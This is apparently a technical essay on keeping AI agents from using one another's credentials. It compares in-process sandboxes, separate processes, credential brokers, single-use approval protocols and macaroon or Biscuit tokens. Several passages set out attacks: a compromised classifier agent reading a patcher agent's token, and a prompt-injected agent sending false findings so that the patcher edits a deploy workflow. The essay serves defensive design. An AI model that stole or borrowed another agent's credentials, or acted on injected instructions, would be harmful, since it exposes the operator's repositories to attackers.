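Separate processes would be unnecessary if a program could isolate its own parts from one another. Java included the Security Manager for this purpose from its first release, letting code with different permissions run in one process. Before a sensitive operation such as opening a file, the Security Manager checked the permissions of all the code on the call stack. Agentic JWT's shim also inspects the call stack, but uses it to choose one agent's identity.

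*JEP 411* (2021) explained why OpenJDK was withdrawing the Security Manager. Developers had to grant every permission an application needed, and they often had to grant a library's permissions to the application that used it as well. The checks were slow, and they could not stop attacks based on speculative execution, in which a processor runs code that may turn out not to be needed.

*JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) removed the ability to enable Java's Security Manager from Java 24 onwards. By then, over 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions, and over 1,200 had to raise their own permissions. Very few applications used the Security Manager, and in Mullan and Buckley's experience, most that did gave their own code every permission. Mullan and Buckley recommend sandboxing the whole Java application with containers, hypervisors or the operating system. Oracle's *The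 Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* adds that a later release will remove the remaining interface.

The Security Manager was withdrawn largely because developers didn't use it, so its withdrawal does not prove that permissions inside a process cannot work. OpenJDK still wants to strengthen the boundaries between Java modules. But a Python shim has less to build on than the Security Manager did, because Python, unlike Java, cannot enforce private fields. A Python developer who wants permissions for each agent would face the same practical problems as Java did, with less help from the language.

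Python once had a module called `rexec` that ran code with a restricted set of functions. Its maintainers disabled it in Python 2.3 because of security holes they could not readily fix, and removed it in Python 3. Victor Stinner, a core Python developer, later wrote another sandbox, pysandbox, but abandoned it in 2013. He recommended putting the whole interpreter inside an external sandbox instead.

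Python is difficult to restrict because code can use nearly any object to reach others. Starting from an empty tuple, code can find the tuple's class, then the base class of all Python objects, then a list of the classes the program has loaded. One of these may offer a way to open files or run commands, even if the sandbox removed the usual functions. Python's failed sandboxes are the most direct evidence against relying on one ordinary Python interpreter to keep the classifier and the patcher separate.

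Chrome's history is more relevant to JavaScript. Web pages from different sites could once share a process, and Chrome relied on its JavaScript engine, V8, to keep them apart. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. The processor discards the results if they aren't, but traces remain in its cache. A script can detect these traces by timing later operations, and use them to work out the contents of memory it isn't allowed to read.

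Google responded by switching on Site Isolation for nearly all desktop users of Chrome 67. It puts pages from different sites in different processes, so each process holds much less worth stealing. Google measured a memory overhead of about 10–13% in real use.

A malicious agent in an ordinary JavaScript program can often reach other agents' objects directly, so it doesn't need Spectre. Spectre becomes important once a developer has closed the easier routes, because a boundary enforced only by the language may still leak secrets that are in the same process.

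### Boundaries that can hold under stricter conditions

Cloudflare's Workers service still runs code from many customers in one process. It gives each customer's script a V8 isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine with its own objects. An isolate starts faster and uses less memory than a process. Cloudflare restricts these scripts much more tightly than an ordinary program restricts the code it runs. They cannot run native code or start threads, and their clock does not advance while they compute, which makes the timing measurements that Spectre attacks need harder.

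Researchers working with Cloudflare still leaked data between isolates by using a remote server as a clock. Their attack extracted about 2 bits a minute. At that rate, an attacker would get only 10 bits of an access token that expires after five minutes, but could read a permanent 256-bit key in 128 minutes. The researchers proposed moving suspicious scripts into their own processes.

Node.js, the usual way to run JavaScript outside a browser, also gives each worker thread its own isolate. But by default, each worker receives a copy of the environment variables and can open the program's files. Moving the classifier to a worker thread therefore separates most of its objects from the patcher's but doesn't provide the protection of Cloudflare's sandbox.

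#### Hardware keys and WebAssembly

Some processors can divide memory inside a process. Memory protection keys label regions of memory, and a processor register controls which labeled regions the running code may access. Ordinary code can change that register, so a 2019 system called ERIM inspects the program's machine code to prevent unauthorized changes. Its developers measured an overhead of less than 1% at 100,000 switches a second between protected and unprotected code.

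In 2020, other researchers bypassed ERIM and a similar system by having the kernel read the protected memory. Linux provides files and functions through which a process can access its own memory, and the protection keys did not block access through them. Such systems therefore also have to restrict requests to the kernel.

Protection keys would be hard to apply to agents in Python, because the interpreter mixes the agents' objects together in memory and needs access to all of them. Protection keys are better suited to a small native library that holds a private key and signs requests. The classifier could still request signatures from the library, as it could from a hardware module.

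WebAssembly, a compact format for programs, gives each module its own block of memory. A module can't reach files or the network except through functions supplied by the program that loads it. A developer could compile a Python interpreter to WebAssembly and run a separate copy for each agent in one process. The classifier would then have no reference to the patcher's objects. But if the loading program gave both agents the same function for sending authenticated GitHub requests, the classifier could still send requests with the patcher's token. This isolation also depends on the WebAssembly runtime having no serious bugs, and it doesn't remove the risk from Spectre.

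#### Code that can use only what it receives

In an object-capability language, code can affect the outside world only through objects that other code has given it. If only the patcher receives the GitHub client, the classifier cannot get it from elsewhere in the program. Hardened JavaScript applies this idea to an existing language. It freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, so one component cannot replace a shared function to capture a token that another component passes to it. However, many existing packages modify those objects and may need changes before they work.

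Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) apply a similar discipline to agents in *L3M*. Their runtime, developed at Amazon, uses Lean, a programming language whose compiler can also check mathematical proofs. A function can fetch a web page only if it receives a value listing the hosts it may contact. They call this value a capability token, but it is an object inside the program, not an access token for a service. Only one module can create it, and code elsewhere that tries to do so does not compile.

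An agent can extend L3M by writing a new tool as a short Lean program. L3M rejects the program if it refers to unsafe functions, uses a kind of access it hasn't declared, or needs a capability the agent lacks. These checks enforce a boundary inside a process, so the agent can write a tool that searches its project files without gaining network access.

Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only properties of individual checks. No theorem covers a whole session or shows that malicious source code cannot affect the machine while L3M loads it. The boundary relies on trusted code such as the Lean compiler and the Linux kernel, and it does not cover attacks such as Spectre. A tool that asks for Amazon cloud credentials receives their values from the user's settings, so the user must still choose which credentials each session receives.

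L3M also runs each agent's session in its own process, so agents with different rights do not share one. Within that process, the language limits the tools that the agent writes. Even the most carefully built of these systems therefore relies partly on the operating system to separate agents.

Agents completed fewer tasks under the restrictions. On 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, L3M's success rate over three attempts was 41.7% with a shell and 27.0% when agents had only tools whose effects were reversible or limited in advance. Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, reached 59.5%. Eisenach and colleagues had not tuned L3M for performance, so its gap with Claude Code can't be attributed to safety restrictions alone. The comparison between the two L3M versions is fairer because both used the same model and runtime.

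### What separate processes cost

Start-up time matters little for agents that run continuously. A bare Python interpreter starts in a fraction of a second, though loading an agent framework can take longer. Amazon has advertised start-up times as low as 125 milliseconds for microVMs on Firecracker, which it developed. *Tracekit Box* gives every job its own Firecracker machine and cites speed as one reason. Either delay would be hard to notice next to a model call unless the program constantly created new agents.

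Giving each agent its own process takes more memory. Suppose a Python process takes 150 MB once it has loaded its framework. Four processes would take 600 MB, which fits on most servers, but 200 would take 30 GB. Forked processes can share memory that neither has changed, but a fork also copies any secrets in the parent's memory. One compromise is to load the framework into a process that has never held a credential and fork every agent from that.

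Wu and colleagues studied the memory that agents hold in microVMs. Much of it sits idle while the agent waits for a model's reply, or remains allocated after a tool has finished. Their system, Tide, lets the software around the model tell the host which memory it can reclaim. They replayed one recorded run of each of six tasks with three coding agents:

| Coding agent | Memory saved | Added running time |
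|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% | 5.1% |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% | 1.1% |
| Codex | 34.2% | 1.9% |

These percentages exclude memory already in use when each replay began, so they don't measure the full memory overhead of a microVM. They do suggest that much of the additional memory is avoidable.

Separate processes also must exchange messages instead of sharing objects. Copying a short message between processes on one machine takes far less time than a model call, but large files and long conversations take longer to copy. The closest measurement is for IsolateGPT, which isolates third-party apps that work with a language model and lets them communicate only through controlled interfaces. Rashidi reports an overhead of under 30% on most queries tested. He also observes that researchers almost never compare isolation designs with other kinds of access control on a shared benchmark, so developers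 have little evidence for choosing between them.

Rewriting the program may be the larger burden. ADK's `session.state` and the context object in OpenAI's SDK are convenient because any tool can use what another has stored there. With separate processes, the developer has to decide what each agent sends and what the receiver accepts. This improves security because a token leaves the patcher only if some code sends it. But a developer who sends the whole context object to save time may send the token with it.

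The message format can also undo the separation. Python's standard queues between processes use a format called pickle, and reading a pickled message can run code that the sender chose. If the patcher read pickled messages from the classifier, the classifier could run code inside the patcher's process and take the patcher's token from memory. Plain JSON with a fixed set of fields avoids this.

*Parallax* (2026) gives an example of a narrow interface. An agent's conversation with the model runs in one process, and its tools run in another. The two processes share no memory, and the first can only send the model's responses to the second and receive results. The first process has no access to files, and its only network connections are to the model and the second process.

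A developer can reduce all this overhead by grouping agents with the same rights into one process. Ten classifiers that need only osv.dev can share a process, because none would gain access by taking another's credentials. The supervisor also has no credentials, but a classifier sharing its process could forge the supervisor's instructions to the patcher.

### The patching program as four processes

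The patching program could run each agent under its own account and keep the separate OAuth registrations described earlier, so that only the planner and the patcher hold GitHub credentials. Each agent would have its own SPIRE identity and private key. A service manager would start all four agents with clean environments. The service manager has administrator rights, but no agent runs inside it.

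The agents could communicate through local sockets. When the classifier identifies the type of a manifest, it might send this message:

```json
{
  "type": "classification",
  "manifest": "requirements.txt",
  "ecosystem": "PyPI"
}
```

The message doesn't need a field for the sender, because the kernel can report which account opened the connection. The receiver should reject any message that contains other fields or comes from an unexpected account.

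The table shows whether the classifier can use the patcher's credential to change a file on GitHub, both in this design and with separate OAuth clients in one process. The outcomes are inferred from how the systems work, and nobody appears to have published a test comparing the two designs.

| Attacker level | Separate clients, one process | Separate clients, processes and accounts |
|---|---|---|
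| 1 | Fails if the classifier's tools use only its own client | Fails, because the classifier's process has no GitHub client |
| 2 | Usually fails unless the classifier can reach the patcher's key or credentials | Fails unless the patcher's secrets reach a shared log, cache or message |
| 3 | Succeeds | Fails unless the classifier can exploit the kernel or the patcher |
| 4 | Succeeds | Fails with only the classifier's account, succeeds with control of the machine |

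At level 1, separate processes prevent a mistake that is easy to make in a shared one. The developer may still register a general GitHub tool for all four agents, but the tool has no credential to attach in the classifier's process. The classifier can still mislead the patcher with a false finding, because the kernel identifies a message's sender but cannot check whether the contents are true.

At level 2, the patcher's account protects its key file from the classifier's file tool, but the operator has to protect shared records too. If all four agents can read and write the same log, a debug line containing the patcher's request headers still exposes its token, though DPoP makes a copied token much less useful.

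Separation helps most at level 3. The classifier can search its whole memory, replace functions and call any code in its own process without finding the patcher's token or key. To use them, it would have to break the kernel's protection or find a flaw in how the patcher reads messages. Unless it does, a request signed with the patcher's key comes from the patcher's process, so GitHub's log is much more useful to an investigator than it would be if the two agents shared a process.

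Level 4 covers both an attacker who controls an account and one who controls the machine. The distinction matters little in a shared process, because one account holds everything. With four accounts, an attacker who controls the classifier's account gains little beyond level 3. An administrator of the machine can still read every process's memory or ask SPIRE for any agent's identity. If the patcher runs in its own virtual machine, an attacker also needs to get past the hypervisor, and moving the patcher to separate hardware removes the route through the hypervisor.

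None of this protects the patcher from direct attacks. It reads manifests that outsiders may have written and holds the write token in memory, so an attacker who runs code in its process can get the token without compromising another agent. If the patcher installs updated packages to test them, their code may also run with access to the token. The developer could run the tests in a fifth process that has no credentials and returns only the results.

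## The case for keeping credentials out of agents altogether

Even in its own process, the patcher holds a GitHub token that an attacker could copy. The alternative is to keep the token outside all four agents, in a broker, which is a separate service that holds credentials and makes authenticated requests for the agents. If the patcher never receives the token, no other agent can read it from the patcher's memory, logs or messages.

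*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual arrangement "authorization by exposure", because a program lets an agent act by handing it a reusable secret. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes instead giving the agent permission for a narrow set of actions, in a form that it can't export. The difference matters most after an attack, when the operator of a compromised agent that held a token has to assume that somebody copied it. If the agent only had access to a broker, the operator can cut that connection, and the attacker has no token to replay.

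### One request through a broker

To replace `requirements.txt`, the patcher might send the broker this message over a local connection:

```json
{
  "operation": "replace_file",
  "repository": "acme/shop",
  "path": "requirements.txt",
  "contents": "flask==3.1.1\n..."
}
```

The message contains neither a token nor a web address. The broker then takes these steps:

1. It identifies the caller. If the patcher has its own account, the operating system can report which account opened the connection.
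2. It looks up the caller's rules. The patcher may replace manifests in `acme/shop`, so the broker continues. It would refuse the same message from the classifier.
3. It builds the GitHub request and adds the token, which exists only in the broker's memory.
4. It sends the request and logs the caller, the operation and the outcome.
5. It returns GitHub's answer to the patcher.

The broker has to control where the token goes. If an agent could choose any address, it could have the broker send the token to an attacker's server. The broker in *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, forwards requests only to approved destinations and limits their rate and size.

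Yu and colleagues point out that a service's response may also contain sensitive data or grant further authority. Some services issue new credentials on request, so a broker that forwards any request to such a service could protect the original token and still give the agent a new one. A fixed operation such as `replace_file` avoids this.

### Proxies and vaults

The simplest brokers accept ordinary web requests and add the credential. *Caging the Agents* runs one as a sidecar, a helper container alongside the agent's own, after an audit found credentials in shell startup files, .env files and configuration files that every account could read. When the agent calls its model provider, it sends the request to a local address, and the sidecar adds the API key and forwards it. The sidecar identifies callers by location and serves whatever runs beside it. According to *Caging the Agents*, an attacker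 who compromises the agent can use the sidecar but can't obtain the keys.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy that runs on the host machine, outside the agent's sandbox. The agent sees only a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`, instead of the key. The proxy determines whether a request matches a declared service, which header to write and which value to put in it. A developer can switch on a `passthrough` option for OAuth, but Docker warns that this sends the real token response into the sandbox.

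Jin and colleagues restrict agents more tightly. Their broker accepts a web request only if it fits a predefined form, and it carries out SSH actions itself, such as running commands on a remote machine. It also ties each permission to a session to prevent replay. They describe a prototype in Rust and a plan for testing it against prompt injection, tool misuse and abuse of SSH.

A token vault stores credentials separately from the agents' code. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes vaults that never expose a credential directly to the agent. Such a vault, or a broker attached to it, must also make the requests that use the credential. If the vault instead checks a process's identity and returns the credential, the credential enters memory that all the agents in the process share.

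HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used secret store, has accepted SPIFFE identities since version 1.21, as Otsuka and colleagues note. It can therefore reliably recognise a process, but not an agent within one. Yu and colleagues judge that HashiCorp's published pattern for AI agents does not keep secrets from a compromised agent, but that two credential proxies, Aegis and IronClaw, do. None of the three ties a permission to one operation that a user approved. Yu and colleagues designed a competing protocol, and they based these ratings on public documentation.

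### Gateways for MCP

A gateway is a broker that many clients share. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes one that a large organization uses in front of dozens of MCP servers. Before the gateway, some teams' servers had no authentication, others used one API key for all callers, and a few used full OAuth. Now clients authenticate to the gateway, and the servers only have to verify the tokens it issues.

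When a person logs in, the gateway keeps the access token and returns an opaque session handle, a reference that means nothing to other services. The client sends the handle with each call. The gateway finds the matching token, renews it if it has expired, and forwards the call.

For an automated program such as the patching program, the operator gives the gateway the outside service's API key in advance. The program authenticates with its own service account, and the gateway attaches the key to each call. In a third arrangement, a person uses a tool that runs under a service account. The gateway first checks that this person may act through that account. Otherwise, anyone who could reach the tool would gain the account's full privileges.

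Kumar and colleagues report on a production system but give no latency figures or attack tests. They describe no key that the client must hold to use the session handle, so the handle works much like a bearer token at the gateway. GitHub would reject the handle, but an agent that found it in a log could present it to the gateway. The handle may also outlast any single token because the gateway keeps renewing the token behind it.

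Service accounts have a similar weakness. They log in with OAuth's password grant, in which the client sends a username and password. Current OAuth security guidance prohibits that grant. The outside service's key stays in the gateway, but the program still holds a password that any of its agents might read.

### SUDP and permission for a single use

The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, or SUDP, delegates one use of a secret instead of the secret itself. It has three parties. The requester is the agent program. The authorizer is usually a person with a passkey, a private key in a phone or security device that signs only after its owner unlocks it. The custodian is the broker. A change to `requirements.txt` would go through these steps:

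1. The program describes the operation, *o*, to the custodian. The description covers the credential to use, the method, the address, a hash of the new contents, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses.
2. The custodian sends *o* to the person's device with a random value, *r*, which it will accept only once.
3. The person reviews the operation. If they approve it, the device computes β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)) and the passkey signs β. H is a hash function, ‖ joins two values, and the label is a fixed text that marks what the signature is for.
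4. The passkey also produces a secret value from which the device derives a key, *W*. The device sends the signature and *W* to the custodian through an encrypted channel that the agents can't read.
5. The custodian marks *r* as used, recomputes β from the operation it received and verifies the signature. It then unlocks the GitHub token with *W*, makes the request and returns the result.

If the classifier altered the file's contents after the approval, H(*o*) and therefore β would change, and the signature would no longer match. Sending the same approval twice also fails, because *r* works only once. The custodian encrypts its stored secrets with a key, *K*, and keeps *K* only in a form that *W* can unlock, so a thief who copies the store can't open it without the passkey.

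Nobody can judge a file from its hash, so the person's device would also have to display the new contents and check that they match the hash. Yu and colleagues require a complete and trustworthy display. They accept that the custodian will carry out a dangerous operation if the person approves it.

A person can also sign a standing grant, which allows unlimited uses within its scope until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest this for frequent, low-risk operations such as reading an inbox. The custodian has to keep *W* until the grant expires, so the secrets are easier to unlock during that time.

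Yu and colleagues built the custodian in about 4,500 lines of Rust and measured its speed on one machine over 100 runs. A mediated call took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with a bearer token. Under a standing grant, the recurring part took 0.52 milliseconds. They simulated the passkey in software, and their measurements exclude the time a person needs to decide. They give written proofs, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for six of the seven security properties they define. The seventh, protection of the custodian's memory, needs special hardware.

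SUDP does not distinguish between agents. Yu and colleagues treat everything a model's output can influence as the requester, including the tools, the scheduler and the agents' memory. All four agents in the patching program would therefore be one requester, and the custodian could identify the operation the person approved but not the agent that proposed it.

### Agent Authenticator, AgentKernel and keys that only sign

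*Agent Authenticator* keeps private keys in a computer's security hardware, with a separate key for each agent and service. A background program outside the agent's account or sandbox signs with these keys. Before an agent can use its key, a person signs a mandate with a passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, its expiry time, and the actions that need fresh approval.

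For routine actions, the background program checks the mandate and signs. The service verifies the signature and issues a short-lived token, which DPoP ties to the agent's key. For an action on the approval list, such as publishing a package, the program first sends a summary to the person's device for approval, which covers only that action.

The model also can't choose which website a signature is for, because the software that runs the agent takes the address from the live connection. An agent tricked into contacting a fake GitHub site therefore has no key for that site.

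The background program recognises callers by process lineage, so it signs only for processes it launched. Where the operating system allows, it also checks the caller's code signature. *Agent Authenticator* acknowledges that most desktop systems cannot prove which process requested a signature, and that an administrator can defeat the lineage check. Agents in one process have the same lineage, so the background program would have to rely on that process to specify which agent's key to use. Nobody has built the full design or measured its performance. In the author's judgement, it would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two.

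In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) place a mandatory layer between agents and their models, tools and storage. They call this layer a kernel, though it is separate from the operating system's. The layer holds each agent's private key and does all the signing, while the agent receives only an opaque signing handle. A central registry signs each agent's identity card, which covers the agent's developer, code, operator and deployment.

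AgentKernel covers agents that run side by side in more detail than the other designs do. Each thread (a line of execution within a process) receives its own temporary token, and each sub-agent its own identity. The kernel limits a sub-agent's permissions to a subset of its parent's. However, threads share memory, so separate tokens alone cannot stop the classifier from using the patcher's. Zou and colleagues add that the kernel maps each token to its own process tree, so that tasks can't interfere with one another's memory. This would separate the two agents, but only because they would no longer share a process.

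Where the kernel runs matters for the same reason. Zou and colleagues criticize Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit because its policy engine runs in the same process as the agents, so the agents could change its policies or bypass it. Yet they allow AgentKernel to run as a library inside the agent's application, where the same objection would apply. AgentKernel also assumes that agents have no other credentials or routes to the services it protects. Zou and colleagues have not yet published full performance and security measurements.

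### How a broker can tell which agent is asking

If the patching program runs as one process, the broker receives every request from the same account, perhaps over the same connection. It can't distinguish the classifier's requests from the patcher's, just as GitHub couldn't when they shared a bearer token, so it must give both the same permissions. The GitHub token is safe from theft, but the classifier can still replace `requirements.txt`.

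The developer could give each agent its own handle for the broker, but code in the process can bypass this in the same ways it can bypass separate OAuth clients, even if each handle is tied to a connection.

A separate channel for each agent gives stronger protection if each agent also has its own process and account, because the broker can then rely on the operating system to identify the caller. With containers, a sidecar for each agent gives similar protection, as long as the classifier can't reach the patcher's sidecar. An attacker who takes over the patcher itself can still request any action the patcher is allowed to take.

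If a person approves each operation, such as a specific change to a specific file, it hardly matters which agent requested it. A classifier that runs code in the shared process could propose a malicious change, or alter the patcher's proposal before the program sends it, but it couldn't sign the approval. The person would see the altered version and could refuse it.

A single-use grant is much weaker if it doesn't specify the operation. Permission for "one write to the repository" could go to whichever agent used it first. A standing grant has the same problem for longer, because any agent in the requesting process can use it until it expires.

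The table shows whether the classifier can change a file through the broker. The outcomes are inferred from the designs, and none of these papers reports a test with two agents in one process.

| Attacker level | Separate handles, one process | Separate processes, accounts and channels | Approval of each exact operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails if the classifier's tools use only its own handle | Fails | Fails unless the person approves a harmful change |
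| 2 | Usually fails unless the classifier finds the patcher's handle | Fails if the broker relies on the account and not on a handle that can leak | Fails unless the person approves a harmful change |
| 3 | Succeeds | Fails unless the classifier can exploit the operating system, the broker or the patcher | Fails unless the person approves a harmful change |
| 4 | Succeeds | Fails with only the classifier's account, succeeds with control of the machine | The same, if the custodian and the passkey are on other machines |

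At level 4, the attacker may also be able to copy the token from a broker on the agents' own machine by reading the broker's memory. If the broker runs on another machine, the attacker can use the token through it but can't copy it.

Approval gives the best result in the table, but it depends on the person paying attention. If the patching program requested 100 approvals a day and each took 20 seconds, somebody would spend 33 minutes a day on them. *Agent Authenticator* warns of approval fatigue and requires fresh approval only for listed actions. Yu and colleagues leave the burden of approvals in realistic use to future work. For the patching program, it seems sensible to run the agents in separate processes and require approval only for merging changes.

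### Revocation and logs

A broker makes it easier to withdraw access. An administrator who suspects a problem with the patcher can change its rule at the broker, which will then refuse the patcher's next request. The patcher has no token in memory that would keep working until it expired. The administrator can also replace the GitHub token in one place without restarting the agents. In AgentKernel, revoking an agent's identity also revokes the identities of all its sub-agents.

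Kumar and colleagues found central records useful in practice. For a security review, a single query of the gateway's log returned everything every agent had done on behalf of every user in the previous month. Previously, somebody would have had to match incompatible logs from many servers.

*Agent Authenticator* would also make its records hard to alter without detection. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so removing or changing a record breaks the chain. Each signature sent to a service includes the newest hash, so the service has independent evidence of the chain at that moment. An administrator could still stop the recording, but that would leave a detectable gap.

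The broker can log which agent made a request only if it can tell its callers apart, which it can't do reliably when two agents share a connection. The broker can also use a different GitHub token for each agent so that GitHub's own log shows which one made each request.

### Delays, outages and concentrated credentials

SUDP added less than a millisecond of computing delay to a direct call. A broker on another machine adds a network trip, and human approval adds seconds or minutes.

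A broker or gateway could make outages more serious. If the broker stops, neither the planner nor the patcher can reach GitHub, and a gateway failure could cut off every MCP server behind it. The operator can run several copies, but each needs access to the credentials. Keeping a spare token in the .env file for emergencies gives up much of the broker's protection.

A broker also gathers credentials in one place, so a successful attack on it may expose all of them. SUDP protects the stored copy well, but its custodian decrypts the whole store each time it uses one secret. An attacker who could read the custodian's memory at that moment would get every secret. Similarly, an attacker who stole the signing key of AgentKernel's registry could forge an identity for any agent.

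Recent incidents partly support this concern. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* describes 2026 breaches at Vercel, a web hosting company, and Composio, which connects agents to outside applications. In both, attackers stole an OAuth token by compromising a supplier, used it to read Gmail and Google Drive data, then took over email accounts and moved into connected systems. The article, written by a security vendor, does not explain what credentials Composio stored or how the attackers got the tokens, so it does not establish that they broke into a token vault.

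## When an agent asks another to act instead of taking its token

Suppose a broker holds the GitHub token, every agent has its own process, and only the patcher may request changes. The classifier can no longer read, replay or borrow the token, but it can still send the patcher findings, because that is its job. An attacker who has misled the classifier through a package description could have it report either of these:

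- `.github/workflows/deploy.yml`, the file that tells GitHub how to build and release the product, needs a new download address.
- `requirements.txt` lists a vulnerable package and should list `flask-patched` instead, a package that the attacker published.

If the patcher's model treats the report as true, the patcher makes the change with its own credential. The broker identifies the caller correctly and GitHub's log records the right agent, but the company is no better off than if the classifier had stolen the patcher's token.

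A strict message format helps somewhat. If the classifier can send only a manifest's name and its ecosystem, it cannot propose a download address or a replacement package, but it can still name the wrong file.

### Hardy's compiler and the patcher

The problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user named the billing file for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

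| Hardy's system | The patching program |
|---|---|
| The user | The classifier |
| The compiler | The patcher |
| The licence to write in the system directory | Permission to write to the repository |
| The file name that the user supplied | The file name in the classifier's finding |
| The billing file | `deploy.yml` |

The compiler's code was correct until the operators gave it the licence. It then ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the rights of the user who started it, and it could not specify which one it was using. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but somebody would have had to update the list of forbidden names for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two, and not all authority concerned files.

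Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

Hardy's rule can't be applied unchanged to the patching program. Hardy's user had some rights to pass on, but the classifier has none at GitHub, so a strict version of the rule would never let the classifier's findings lead to a change. The right to change a particular file has to come from somewhere else, such as the code that starts each job, and the patching program should treat the classifier's finding only as information.

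### Whether asking and taking are the same problem

Goswami treats obtaining a bearer token and prompting a co-resident agent to reuse it as one problem, pairing them in a single sentence. He argues that the service cannot distinguish authorised intent from unauthorised execution in either case. In both, the weaker agent benefits from the stronger one's authority. The two can also look alike in code. When a program offers its agents to one another as tools, calling the patcher differs little from calling a function that attaches the patcher's token.

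Others treat such requests as a separate authorization problem. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that a prompt injection is dangerous only if the agent has the authority to carry out the injected instructions, and that the remedy is therefore to limit what agents may do, individually and in combination. Prakash likewise holds that a token cannot prevent an agent from misusing the tools it was given. On this view, credential isolation still works as intended when one agent asks another to act, because each agent uses only its own credential.

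The designs disagree, mostly implicitly, about whether asking an agent to act and taking its token are the same problem. If they are, the token should record who asked and why, so that GitHub can refuse the patcher's request. Standard token exchange doesn't permit such a refusal. If they are separate problems, a developer can isolate credentials with existing tools and then limit the patcher's actions, whoever asks for them.

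Treating token theft and asking another agent to act as separate problems gives better guidance, because their remedies barely overlap. Giving each agent a private key doesn't prevent misuse when the patcher signs the request itself. A perfect record of who asked wouldn't be enough either, since the classifier legitimately contributes to most jobs. But Goswami is right to open his specification with the case of asking, because it requires only an attacker at level 1. A developer who prevents only theft therefore leaves the easiest attack open.

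### Binding a token to a workflow step

Agentic JWT's optional workflow checks are meant to keep the patcher's actions within an approved plan. In Goswami's design, the company registers each workflow as an ordered list of steps. It can specify which agent may carry out a step, and it can mark a step as required, as needing approval, or as an approval gate, where somebody gives that approval.

Suppose the classifier persuades the patcher to edit a file before the planner has made a plan. The main fields of the patcher's token request would be:

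```json
{
  "agent_id": "patcher",
  "workflow_step": "step_3_apply_patch",
  "requested_scopes": ["repo:write"],
  "delegation_context": {
    "completed_steps": ["step_1_analyze_manifest"]
  }
}
```

The authorization server finds that step 2, creating the plan, is required and missing. It refuses with the error `workflow_step_unauthorized`, and the patcher gets no token.

If the classifier sends its false finding after the planner has finished, the request lists both earlier steps, so the server issues a token. The token identifies the workflow, the step and the patcher, but not a file, so the patcher can use it to change `deploy.yml`. Goswami describes an intent as permission for exactly one concrete task, but his token identifies only the step the task belongs to.

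The token also contains a hash of the chain of delegating agents and another of the completed steps, each cut to 16 hexadecimal characters. Goswami suggests that services can use these to detect a skipped step or an altered chain, but a service would have to know which values to expect. Even then, the chain hash would not reveal the classifier's part, because an agent that only writes a finding hasn't delegated anything.

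An approval gate could stop both harmful changes if a person reviews the finished edit. In the specification, however, the gate is just another completed step, and the approval isn't tied to the contents the person saw. If the gate comes before the edit, the patcher can still write something other than what the person approved.

### Narrowing a credential with macaroons

Attenuation means narrowing the rights of a credential before passing it on. An ordinary OAuth client must ask the authorization server for a narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature is computed with HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short value that nobody can compute without the key.

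Suppose GitHub issued macaroons, and a small launcher started each job in the patching program. The launcher is ordinary code with no model, and it runs in its own process. The patcher would get its credential as follows:

1. GitHub chooses a secret key *K* and a random identifier *N*, and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *N*). It gives *N* and *s*₀ to the launcher. This macaroon permits any change to the repository.
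2. The launcher adds the caveat `path == requirements.txt` and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, `path == requirements.txt`). The old signature serves as the key for the new one.
3. It adds a second caveat, `time < 10:45`, and computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, `time < 10:45`).
4. It gives the patcher *N*, the two caveats and *s*₂, and keeps *s*₀ and *s*₁ to itself.

When the patcher sends a request, GitHub uses *N* to find *K* and repeats the calculation. If the result equals *s*₂, nobody has altered the caveats, and GitHub checks each of them against the request. Regardless of the output of the patcher's model, a change to `deploy.yml` fails the first caveat.

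The patcher cannot remove the time limit, because it would need *s*₁, which it cannot compute from *s*₂. It can add more caveats, using *s*₂ as the next key. The macaroon works much like Hardy's capability, since it identifies the file and permits the change. This holds only if the patcher has no broader credential it could use instead.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the launcher could require a fresh statement from an approval service confirming that somebody has reviewed the job. The approval service returns this statement as a second macaroon, called a discharge, which can have its own caveats, such as expiring after a few minutes. The patcher's software binds the discharge to the main macaroon before sending both, so a dishonest recipient can't reuse the discharge elsewhere.

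Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires *K* and anyone who has *K* can forge macaroons. Madden (2024) also gives practical reasons for caution: macaroons have no formal standard, and the library that serves as an informal one is quirky and not widely liked.

### Signed chains in Biscuit and AIP

Biscuit is a token format that replaces the shared key with public-key signatures, so a service can verify a token without being able to forge one. A holder narrows a Biscuit by appending a signed block. Restrictions are rules in Datalog, a small logic language. Prakash's protocol, AIP, uses an ordinary signed JWT for a single call and a Biscuit when one agent delegates to another. A Biscuit for the patching program might contain:

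```text
Block 0   signed by the company
          tools: read_file, replace_file   max_depth: 2   expires: 11:00
Block 1   signed by the launcher, for the patcher
          tools: replace_file              expires: 10:45
          context: "update vulnerable packages in acme/shop"
```

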